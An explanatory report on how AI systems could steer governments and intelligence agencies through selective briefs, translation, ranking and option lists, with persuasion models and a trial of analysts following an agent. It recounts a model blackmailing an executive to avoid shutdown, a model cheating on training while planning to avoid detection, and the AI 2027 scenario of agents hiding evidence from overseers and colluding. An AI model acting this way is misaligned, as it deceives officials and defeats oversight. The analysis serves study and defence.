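# How AI systems could influence governments, intelligence agencies and foreign states

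## What does it mean for an AI system to influence a government?

AI influence on governments is the effect that AI systems have on what states believe and do, through the people and documents that inform their decisions. It may affect a whole government, one of its agencies or armed forces, or a single official acting for it. The AI system is usually a large language model, which learns patterns from vast amounts of text and produces new text, or an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with software tools such as email or a web browser.

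Suppose an AI agent selects, orders and words the reports in an official's morning intelligence brief. Overnight, one report came in that a neighbouring country's troops were moving towards the border, and another that the same units go there every autumn for an exercise. The agent puts the first at the top and leaves out the second. Every sentence in the brief is true, but without the second report the official takes the movements for a threat and asks for reinforcements.

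*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a similar scene in which the reader is an intelligence analyst. The scene is still imaginary, but at least one agency is working towards it. Graves reports that in April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency's analysts would have AI co-workers within a couple of years to help draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment.

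Much information is lost between a raw report and a decision, with or without AI. Agencies collect far more intercepted calls, satellite images, embassy cables and accounts from human sources than any senior official could read. Analysts pick the items that seem relevant to a question, decide how far to trust each source and write an assessment. They attach a level of confidence to each key judgement, such as moderate confidence that an attack this month is unlikely. Colleagues challenge the draft, somebody shortens it, and the official who gets the short version weighs it against costs, allies and domestic politics. People late in this process mostly see what the earlier steps left in. Graves's example is the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but the reports seemed unimportant because it firmly assumed that Egypt would not attack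 before it had air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone.

The influence on the official with the brief is hard to classify. Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject, which is how Simon (2026) distinguishes it from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Manipulation changes someone's mind or conduct by bypassing or deceiving their judgement. Deception is narrower because it requires a false belief, which a true statement can produce as well as a lie can. Flattery, for example, can manipulate someone without deceiving them. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target believes or does, usually with its source or purpose hidden, and it may use any of these methods.

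The official could have rejected the brief's reasoning but could not inspect a missing report. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Steering therefore means here any influence by an AI system on a decision, whether rational or manipulative, and whether or not anyone intended it. Deference means adopting the system's choice in place of one's own independent judgement.

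### Who, if anyone, slanted the brief?

The same page could have different causes. A state or a firm may be using the AI system as a tool. For example, a foreign intelligence service may have tampered with the model, or the supplier may have instructed it to favour the supplier's interests. The aims are then human, and states and firms have long pursued such aims by other means.

It may also be that nobody chose the slant. Perhaps the people who rated summaries during training preferred ones that opened with something alarming, and the model learned to open its summaries that way. This is a lean, the option an AI system favours when more than one answer is defensible.

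An AI system could also influence a government because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For instance, it might slant a brief to help bring about a crisis that would lead the armed forces to hand more work to AI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made similar distinctions in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said that most people who think about AI safety worry either about a bad actor with a powerful tool or about an AI that takes over on purpose. He found a less discussed possibility scarier, in which the whole world talks to one model and it subtly convinces everyone of something without intending to. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade. That is a fair objection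 to Altman's scenario, but it applies less to the brief, because a report was missing and nobody argued with the official.

An investigator cannot tell from a single brief which cause produced a slant, but might be able to from a few hundred. If somebody is using the system as a tool, they should have left traces, such as an instruction in its configuration, doctored training data or planted documents in the archive it searches. The slant should serve whoever left them, and it should vanish when the agency runs an untouched copy of the model on untouched files. If the cause is a lean in the model itself, the untouched copy will make the same choices, including for other customers and on subjects where nobody stands to gain. If the system is misaligned, the investigator would look for a slant that grows when the subject is the system's own access, oversight or replacement, and shrinks when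 there are signs of an audit.

In practice, the tests would give less clear results. A saboteur inside the developer could build a slant into every copy of the model, and a capable misaligned system could keep its slant small and steady. Either slant would pass for a lean. The tests would also have to rule out plain error. Graves treats an invented answer as an accuracy problem and a break-in through faulty software as a cybersecurity problem. Her own question, which she takes from counterintelligence, applies when a system has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, while its workings remain hard to inspect.

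Inspection has improved somewhat. The AI developer Anthropic has a technique that translates part of a model's internal numerical activity into ordinary language. According to Graves, it indicated that two of the company's models believed they were being tested more often than they said in their written answers. In another case, a model cheated on a training task while its internal activity included thoughts about how to avoid detection. The translation is partial, so it cannot prove what a system's goals are, but reviewers who read only the written answers might well have missed both findings.

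Even striking behaviour can be hard to classify. In a controlled experiment of June 2025, which Graves also recounts, Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a fictional company's email account. Claude found emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the 16 models that Anthropic then tested in similar set-ups showed some propensity to blackmail. This looks like a system acting on an aim of its own, but Anthropic later explained that the model may have been completing a familiar script, since its training text is full of stories about machines that resist being switched off. If that is right, the blackmail was something like a learned tendency. Knowing this would not help the executive, but it would help the developer, because it suggests that changes to training could correct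 the behaviour. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a newer model's blackmail rate was near zero.

### How the influence reaches an official

The morning brief is an example of the first of three routes of influence, the government's own internal documents. The AI system works inside the institution, and what it chooses to include appears under the institution's name. Readers may not know which sentences the system wrote or which reports it left out.

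An AI system can also influence an official through open conversation. For example, an official who asks a chatbot about a sanctions package knows that the answer comes from a machine and can argue back. Most experiments on AI persuasion resemble this case, since they measure whether people's views change after a chat.

A covert channel delivers a message to its target while hiding its true origin. For example, an official might get a call in a colleague's cloned voice or read an article attributed to a made-up expert.

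Any of the causes can operate through any of the routes, and the routes can combine. For example, a foreign intelligence service might covertly plant a false article on the web, and an AI agent inside a ministry might then find it and cite it in a brief.

One practical difference between them is how easily they get attention. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly points out that volunteers in experiments have agreed to listen, which people outside experiments mostly have not. The need to get attention limits cold approaches from strangers and fake accounts on social media, but it hardly limits the brief, which the official reads as part of the job.

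### Reflexive control

From the 1960s, Soviet theorists studied how to get an opponent to make the wrong decision of his own free will, a method they called reflexive control. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) defines it as conveying specially prepared information to a partner or opponent so that he voluntarily makes the decision the initiator wants. V. A. Lefebvre, one of the early theorists, described it as one enemy transmitting to another the reasons or bases for making decisions.

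The initiator first studies what the theorists called the opponent's filter, the stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience a commander uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The initiator then looks for the weak link in that filter and supplies information that will pass through it and make the desired decision look sensible. The opponent has to reach that decision independently, and the initiator has to keep secret which decision it is.

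Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military writer, argued that the side with the higher "degree of reflex" has the better chance of winning. A side that plans without regard to what its opponent will do has a degree of zero. A side that models its opponent, but assumes the opponent is not modelling it in return, has a degree of one. A side that takes into account that its opponent is at degree one has a degree of two, and so on. Major General M. D. Ionov, another military theorist, listed the practical means of influencing an enemy: applying pressure through shows of force, supplying false information about the situation, interfering with how the enemy makes decisions (for example, by publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine), and changing how much time the enemy has to make them.

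Some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as a classic case of the technique. They say the Soviet Union exhausted its economy by spending heavily to keep pace with what Washington said it had achieved. This is weak evidence that the technique works, because people on the losing side reconstructed the story afterwards, and in hindsight almost any bad decision can look like the result of an opponent's plan. The theory is more useful for explaining how information, even when true, can control someone who remains free to reject it. This counts as manipulation because the sender selects the information and hides the purpose.

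Thomas noted in 2004 that in the information age the filter consists of machine data processors as well as human ones. An AI agent that picks the items for an official's brief fits this description closely. An adversary who learns what the agent tends to rank highly can aim prepared information at the agent without considering the official. Leonenko expected computers to make deception harder, because a side that can process more data and calculate more options can detect it more easily. The same system could have both effects, and the outcome would then depend largely on whether the agency or its adversary knows the agent's tendencies better.

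### Where the worry comes from

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described how AI might persuade people in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), before the systems that now seem able to do it existed. She set a very high bar for "highly competent persuasion": a person who has been told to expect lies and fake images talks to an AI avatar for as long as they like, and about half the time comes away trusting it over other sources for at least the next few days. She also described two milder versions. One is a companion that, after some months, has about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner. The other is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user turns to it on questions where they cannot check the answer, and lets it filter the news. Its personalised summaries do for a private user what the morning brief does for an official.

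Barnes thought that machine learning was well suited to persuasion because feedback is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people talk to the system and then report their opinions. But she also argued that being easy to manipulate would have harmed our ancestors, so evolution should have left few easy tricks to find. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She put the chance that highly competent persuasion would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning at 15%, and the chance for the companion and for the assistant at 30% each. She called these "very made-up numbers", and judged the whole threat perhaps ten times smaller than the more standard scenarios in which AI systems escape control.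 Governments appear in the essay mainly as users of persuasive AI on their own populations or on foreigners, and an AI influencing the government itself was not yet the central concern.

Altman's forecast reached a far larger audience, though he gave far less argument for it. On 25 October 2023 he wrote on X that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He did not explain what those outcomes might be, as Fox News (2023) noted. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said he had been proved right within two years. Tadepalli finds that AI systems now beat expert human persuaders in experiments, but he sees no sign of comparable power in elections or foreign influence operations. Altman did not say how to measure "superhuman" persuasion,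 so we cannot tell from his post which assessment is right.

Two fictional scenarios from 2025, both written to make an argument, shifted the worry to the centre of government. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) present theirs, *AI 2027*, as a best guess and say they aim for predictive accuracy. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also say that they hope none of it happens, and that 2027 was only their most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, while their median estimates were somewhat later.

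Their story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 has aims of its own. A committee of company and government representatives hears the warnings and, in the darker of two endings, votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop or slow down and makes sure that none appears, while evidence for trusting it arrives quickly and well presented. By the end of 2027 members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it directly, many of them for hours a day. It slants its advice, plays down arguments for actions against its interests, and trades favours between politicians. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using AI to build new weapons, including the means for a nuclear first strike. The Chinese AI systems, which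 have already agreed with Agent-5 to support one another against the humans, tell Beijing the same about America. Each side responds by handing more of its military to AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarises the other ending, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, the other scenario, also uses invented events to make its argument. Such a story can show that a chain of steps is coherent, but not that any of the steps is likely.

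*AI 2027* deliberately keeps its AI's persuasion ordinary. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they are not claiming a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything, and that their plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Cowen's doubt about how persuadable people are therefore does little to weaken the scenario. The plot does require a system with hidden aims and officials who let it choose the evidence they see, so a sceptic would do better to challenge one of those assumptions.

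## How could an AI system steer a government through its own documents?

According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency's AI co-workers would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis. He said they would also sort incoming material and flag trends for review, but would leave the thinking to the analysts. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

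Ellis added that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people contributed to it. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted the speech, calls the report "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. A model that worked alone would have chosen every fact in the report, giving it much more room to steer readers than if it had only tidied an analyst's prose.

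By any of these accounts, the CIA has changed somewhat in a short time. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, describes OSIRIS, an agency platform that summarises publicly available material and answers questions about it through a chatbot. She stresses that OSIRIS does not produce analytic products.

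CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the agency would take "smart risks" with AI, but that only people can decide which path to follow. However, an official who makes every such decision can still depend on an AI system for the list of options and the arguments for each.

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, has given far more people access to AI. By the department's count in May 2026, its portal GenAI.mil had over 1.3 million users in its first five months. Later reports gave 1.5 million in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and 1.7 million in July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A late September report gave more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The portal began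 with Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*) reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. Cameron Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*). He wants to take the portal to higher classification levels.

Particular uses of AI are more informative about its influence than user counts, which treat someone who asks a model to polish a leave request the same as someone who asks it for a threat assessment. As Hale's title indicates, Pentagon officials talk openly about generating reports to Congress with AI, so the text reaches the people who are supposed to oversee the department. An army team also built an agent to write spot reports, short accounts of events on the ground, for the White House task force on the football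 World Cup. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the agent cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. This gave officials more time to respond, but somebody probably also spent less time reading the underlying messages.

Less is publicly known about classified work. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. It said this would "streamline data synthesis" and support decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024.

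### From collection to options

In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Martin writes that decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service because they cannot watch a foreign missile base or sit in on another government's meetings. A service that hands part of this work to an AI system delegates it a second time, perhaps without the decision-maker knowing.

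Policy work outside intelligence has a similar structure. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. They assume that none of these steps is neutral, because there is always more information than anyone can attend to. An AI system that chooses what gets attention at any step can shift the conclusion without writing a false sentence.

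An AI system could first influence what intelligence a government collects. Suppose a neighbouring country's troops are moving towards the border, and an AI agent recommends targets for the next satellite passes. It chooses the border, where the tanks are, over the depots and field hospitals behind it, where an army that meant to fight would be stocking up on fuel and blood. The analysts get sharp pictures of tanks but none of the depots or hospitals, so they can truthfully write that they have no evidence that the movement is only an exercise. This gap is hard to find afterwards because the missing pictures were never taken.

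Searching a database or the web involves a smaller version of this choice. The War Department says Gemini on GenAI.mil retrieves documents and checks its answers against Google Search, and that this makes them reliable and greatly reduces the risk of invented ones. That may well be true, but the ranking of the search results then helps to decide which facts the answer is based on.

An AI system could also steer a government through translation. A general on an intercepted call might use a phrase that could mean either "we will respond" or "we will retaliate". Both translations are defensible, and human translators would probably split between them. A biased model may choose "retaliate" in every call it translates, making a whole army sound angrier than it is. Ewbank lists translation and transcription among the CIA's existing uses of AI.

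A summary can drop the details readers need to judge how far to trust a report. "A source with indirect access heard that ammunition was arriving" becomes "a source reported that ammunition was arriving", which is still true. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) warns that language models make errors of omission and cannot detect whether relevant context is missing.

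Ranking matters because busy people stop reading before the end. If the agent sorts reports by urgency, which is a sensible rule, reports of troop movements will appear above a note about last year's exercise.

An AI system drafting an assessment can choose how to word a probability even when everyone agrees on the number. If the chance of an attack is one in five, "we cannot rule out an attack" and "an attack is unlikely" are both accurate, but the first is more likely to make an official act. Fluent writing adds to the effect. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Pfaff teaches at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, and was giving her own views in the CIA's journal.

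Finally, an AI system could steer a decision through the options it lists. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a language model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Suppose the model suggests sending one, two or three brigades, and correctly describes the cost and risk of each. Sending two now looks like the moderate choice. The list doesn't include calling the Russian defence ministry to ask about the movements, and the commander may never think of it. Pfaff describes this kind of effect when she writes that AI has moved "upstream", to where people frame a problem and construct the options.

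AI may soon also affect who can read a document. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that on 5 October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI-aided tools to classify and declassify documents. If such a tool classified the report on the autumn exercise too highly, the colleague who could have corrected the alarm might lack the clearance to read it. But the department's present system, which relies on people, has high error rates and often overclassifies, so the tools might make more information available than they restrict.

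Small shifts at several steps can add up to a large one. Suppose that each of the six steps, from collection to options, would by itself raise an official's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 58%, or from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of about 1.4 to 1. If nobody corrects the shifts along the way, the odds after six steps are 1.4 to the sixth power, or about 7.5 to 1, which makes the official 88% sure of an attack.

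The calculation assumes that every step errs in the same direction. With different people at each step, some of the errors would probably cancel out, but that is less likely when one model does the collecting, summarising and drafting. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination concurrently, with AI connecting them. That could make intelligence much faster, but it would leave fewer points at which a different person or model looks at the material.

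### Ten reports, three of them missing

Leaving things out is the simplest of these methods, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an official thinks an attack is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Ten reports come in overnight. Five are each twice as likely to turn up if an attack is coming as if it is not, so each doubles the odds. The other five each halve the odds. These changes cancel out, so if the official reads all ten reports, he still puts the chance at 50%.

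Suppose that the brief has room for seven reports and the agent ranks them by urgency. All five alarming reports go in, followed by two of the reassuring ones. Five doublings and two halvings leave the odds at 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Nobody deleted anything or wrote a false sentence, and the brief looks balanced because it includes some reassuring evidence.

Most of the increase comes from the first few omissions. Leaving out one reassuring report would raise the chance to 67%, and leaving out two would raise it to 80%.

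A summary can have a similar effect even if it includes every report. If two of the five alarming reports trace back to the same informant, together they should double the odds only once, so the correct odds are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. An official who does not know they share a source will count both and stay at 50%.

These figures hold only if the reports are otherwise independent and the official combines them well, which people often don't. The official must also not know how the agent chose the reports. Knowing the agent's selection rule looks like a good defence, because an official who knew that ten reports had come in, and that the brief held the seven most urgent, could work out that the missing three were reassuring and return to 50%.

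### Steering a reader who knows the rule

Knowing how information was chosen is only a partial defence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, showed that someone who controls what a reader learns can shift the reader's actions, even if the reader knows exactly how the information was chosen and reasons perfectly. Their example has a prosecutor and a judge, but the argument applies equally well to the border case.

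Suppose an attack is coming on 30 of every 100 mornings, and the official knows this. The official sends reinforcements whenever an attack seems at least 50% likely. The firm that supplies the brief wants reinforcements sent as often as possible, perhaps because it also sells the army its transport. The firm has to announce in advance its rule for raising an alarm in the brief, and then stick to it.

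The firm's best rule is to raise the alarm on all 30 mornings when an attack is coming and on 30 of the 70 quiet ones. The firm gives the all-clear on the other 40. An alarm is correct half the time, which is just enough for the official to act. The official therefore sends reinforcements on 60 mornings out of 100, twice as often as the danger requires. The official would send them on 30 mornings if the brief were fully candid, and never if there were no brief, because a 30% chance of attack is below the official's threshold.

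If p is the official's starting probability of an attack and t is the higher probability at which the official acts, the firm can trigger action with probability p/t, but no higher. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The limit exists because at least a share t of the alarms must be correct, and the number of real attacks is fixed. If the brief raised the alarm on 61 mornings out of 100, only 30 of those alarms would be correct. That is just under half, so the official would ignore them all.

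The false alarms need not contain false sentences. On those mornings the brief could lead with the troop movements and leave out the exercise.

The official also gains nothing from the brief, so all the benefit of the information goes to the firm. On the 40 all-clear mornings, the official would have kept the troops at home anyway. On the 60 alarm mornings, sending them is, by the official's own standards, no better than keeping them at home.

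The theory requires the firm to be able to commit to a rule, and in this respect it may suit AI systems better than human advisers. A human adviser who wanted reinforcements would be tempted to raise the alarm every morning, and an official who realised this would stop listening, so the adviser would have no influence. An AI system with fixed training and fixed instructions can hold to a rule more dependably than most people can, at least until its next update.

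The theory also assumes that the official knows the rule, and few officials will. Someone who took every alarm at face value might send reinforcements on all 100 mornings. Even after noticing that most of the attacks never came, that official may not realize the alarms were false, because the reinforcements could appear to have deterred the attacks.

Other assumptions make the firm look stronger than it would be. It has to know which mornings are quiet, and if its reports are as patchy as most intelligence, it will manage fewer than 60. Someone also has to want a particular outcome and design the rule to get it. An unintended lean might move the official more or less than this, in either direction.

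Rival sources, the most natural defence, work less well than one might expect. Suppose that on half of the quiet mornings, picked at random, the embassy can prove that no attack is coming. If the firm knows this, it can raise the alarm on 60 quiet mornings instead of 30. The embassy disproves 30 of those false alarms, leaving 30 false and 30 correct alarms unchallenged. An unchallenged alarm is therefore still right half the time, and reinforcements still go out on 60 mornings.

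The embassy limits the firm only if it can give proof on more than 40 of the 70 quiet mornings. If it can do so on 63 of them, reinforcements go out on at most 37 mornings. This simple model leaves out that a real official would probably get rid of the brief after finding it misleading 30 times. Even so, when a rival source exposes some distortions, the rest can become more convincing. All of this assumes that the embassy's reports reach the official separately from the brief. If they pass through it, the firm can leave them out too.

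### The system as an insider

Graves argues that intelligence agencies should think of an AI system with this kind of access and discretion as an insider. Security designed only to detect break-ins will miss misuse by someone the institution has given access.

To Graves, the cases of two American spies suggest that an insider who understands monitoring checks can shape what they find. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence while he spied for Moscow, and he compromised American operations and sources for more than two decades. Routine checks did not catch him, and the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames, at the CIA, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible income.

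Her closest comparison is Kim Philby, a senior MI6 officer who spied for the Soviet Union for decades. He ran the section that worked against Soviet intelligence and later became MI6's chief liaison with the American services. He stole secrets, but he also worked where MI6 turned information into judgements. He knew what his own service suspected, which sources it valued and where doubts were forming. An AI agent that reads the raw reports and drafts the key judgements would be in a similar position.

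Philby wanted to deceive his colleagues, but an AI system may have no such aim. Graves accepts this, and her other comparison, the Yom Kippur War, addresses that case. The Agranat Commission, which investigated Israel's failure to foresee the attack, treated the intelligence service's fixed assumptions about Egypt and Syria as central. Those assumptions could mislead Israel without anyone betraying it. Philby is therefore the better comparison for a misaligned system or one that a foreign service has sabotaged, while the Yom Kippur War better fits a system that leans toward certain conclusions without aiming to deceive. For instance, Graves wonders whether a model trained on a great deal of doomsday writing might read the evidence as pointing to doom.

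An AI system differs from Philby in scale as well as motive. He held one job at a time, while the same model can work at every desk in an agency. But an agency can also copy a model and question the copies, which MI6 could not do with Philby. Graves's remedies build on that difference.

Her argument shows what an AI system could do from an insider's position, but she gives no case in which a deployed system slanted a real assessment.

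### Would review catch it?

An intelligence officer might reply that agencies already have defences against a slanted draft. Colleagues review it, and analytic standards call for dissent, devil's advocates and alternative explanations. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, told the SCSP summit that a human has to stay in the loop so that analysts can experiment without exposing policymakers to unrefined output. Senior officials also hear from several agencies, as well as embassies and allies.

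Human review works well against some kinds of error. A reviewer who checks a citation will notice if the source is invented or a figure is misquoted. If a draft called a routine military exercise an invasion, analysts who know the country well would probably object.

An omission is harder to see, because the reviewer has only the document. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the rival explanations considered and the biases weighed, usually do not accompany the finished document. The reviewer can go back to the raw reports, and in the example of the ten reports, pulling three at random would give a 71% chance of finding at least one that the brief had left out. But a real archive may hold thousands of reports on the subject, nearly all of them rightly left out, so finding one that the brief does not mention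 would not show that the brief had omitted anything it should have included.

Some of an AI system's conclusions cannot be checked against any one document. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, in which an AI system combines maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans to predict which military units will struggle over the next 60 days. Lee worries about secrecy because the prediction may be more sensitive than anything that went into it. The prediction is also hard to review, since testing it would mean redoing much of the work that the system was meant to save.

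Pfaff warns that an analyst with a heavy workload may accept AI-written content uncritically. Speakers at the SCSP summit raised the same concern, calling it automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's confident output. The first reviewer may also be an AI system, since Ellis wants such systems to compare drafts with tradecraft standards. A draft that omitted the report on the exercise could still do well on that comparison if it cited its sources properly, gave a confidence level and mentioned an alternative.

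Using several sources helps only to the extent that they are independent. If the CIA, the Pentagon and an embassy all use the same model to summarise their reporting, an official may mistake the model's bias for agreement between the three. Pfaff fears a similar effect within a single agency, where AI may draw analysts towards the most common interpretation. Ellis said that the CIA wants to buy from several companies, mainly so that no one company can limit what the agency does, and GenAI.mil now offers models from three. Using different companies' models should reduce the risk, though models trained on much the same text may share some biases.

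The Yom Kippur War counts against the objection too. Israel had experienced people to assess the reports, but they shared the same assumptions. This was a human failure, so it gives no reason to think that AI would do worse than people, but it suggests that review is weakest where a draft rests on mistaken assumptions that the reviewers share.

AI could even make omissions easier to catch. Analysts have rarely had time to write down every report they set aside and why. The Cipher Brief argues that well-designed AI tools can record each step of the work, giving reviewers a log they could search and audit. In Graves's imaginary morning brief, such a log would at least show that the agent had seen a report and dropped it, although the agent's stated reason might not be the real one. For now this is mostly a proposal. Pfaff wrote in June 2026 that current policy and tradecraft frameworks are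 not equipped to answer how to audit AI's influence on analysis.

Review therefore looks most useful against false statements, and against large slants on subjects the reviewers know well. It looks least useful against small, steady omissions in areas where few people have read the raw reports. This judgement is based on how the process works on paper, and professionals may behave differently in practice.

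## Do professionals notice when an AI system steers their work?

Two randomised experiments from late 2026 tested how well an AI system can steer people who do not know that it favours one side, and their results seem to conflict. In October, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported that professional analysts chose the option their AI agent favoured 86% of the time. In November, Kalla's field experiment found that eight weeks of hidden argument by an AI system hardly changed people's political views.

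### The Anthropic trial

The October trial included 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to work out what a programme or event caused. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the other 11 chose to work without an agent. They had to judge whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand or end its advisory programme.

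The analysts had to make four decisions, each between two reasonable options: how to measure productivity, how to make the comparison, how to weight the data, and whether to count every farm in the cooperative or only those in the programme. For example, productivity could mean the harvest per hectare or the harvest per unit of input, as The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains. A programme that gets farmers to buy more fertiliser could improve the first figure without improving the second.

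The researchers decided by coin flip which options each agent would favour, and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it. Because the coin flips were independent of the analysts' views, the analysts would have chosen the favoured option about half the time if the agent had no influence.

The rate was similar across the four decisions. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to count. If half of all decisions would have gone the agent's way regardless, the agent changed about 72% of the rest. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few analysts. But even if each analyst counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be about 10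 percentage points, which still leaves 86% well above 50%.

Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The coin should have made disagreement and agreement about equally common, so these analysts ended up on the agent's side about 77% of the time. That is below the overall rate, so the agent did better with analysts who had not yet stated a view.

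Addy Osmani, an engineer on the Claude Code team, writes down a hypothesis before he starts an agent on a serious task. Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences* reports that he explained in a post on X that it is hard to imagine other solutions after reading a well-written answer. The trial suggests that this habit may help a little, though the analysts who started with a view may also have known the subject best.

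The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, and when it did not, 36% did. This difference could be due to chance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a p-value of 0.037 for the simple comparison and 0.069 for the main analysis, which adjusts for some of the analysts' characteristics. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them, putting both above 0.05.

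By that stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a rule that a gain of 3–4% would justify expanding it, which left less room for argument. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions, so the agent may already have influenced the recommendation through them.

### Whose judgement was it?

When the analysts explained their decisions afterwards, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from the agent. The others may still have noticed, since people justifying a method normally give the reason for it without saying where they heard it. TecnoAndroid also says it is unclear whether the analysts did this knowingly.

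Of the analysts, 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. They may have been partly right, since the agent had less effect on the recommendation than on the methods. However, Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the ones who said it took the lead. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as those who did not. An agency would therefore learn little about AI influence by asking its analysts.

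TecnoAndroid fairly objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument is not giving up one's autonomy. The agent persuaded the analysts openly, and neither option was a mistake. But if the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have persuaded most of them to choose the other option, so each analyst could have a good reason for a choice that the coin had largely determined.

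The trial can't show how much of this was persuasion and how much was deference, because the agent always argued for its option. A second group whose agent stated a preference without giving reasons would help separate the two.

An agency might accept some steering in return for better work. Analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, against 90 for those without one. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone. But the 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, and Mediafax reports that the researchers warned the agent may not explain these differences.

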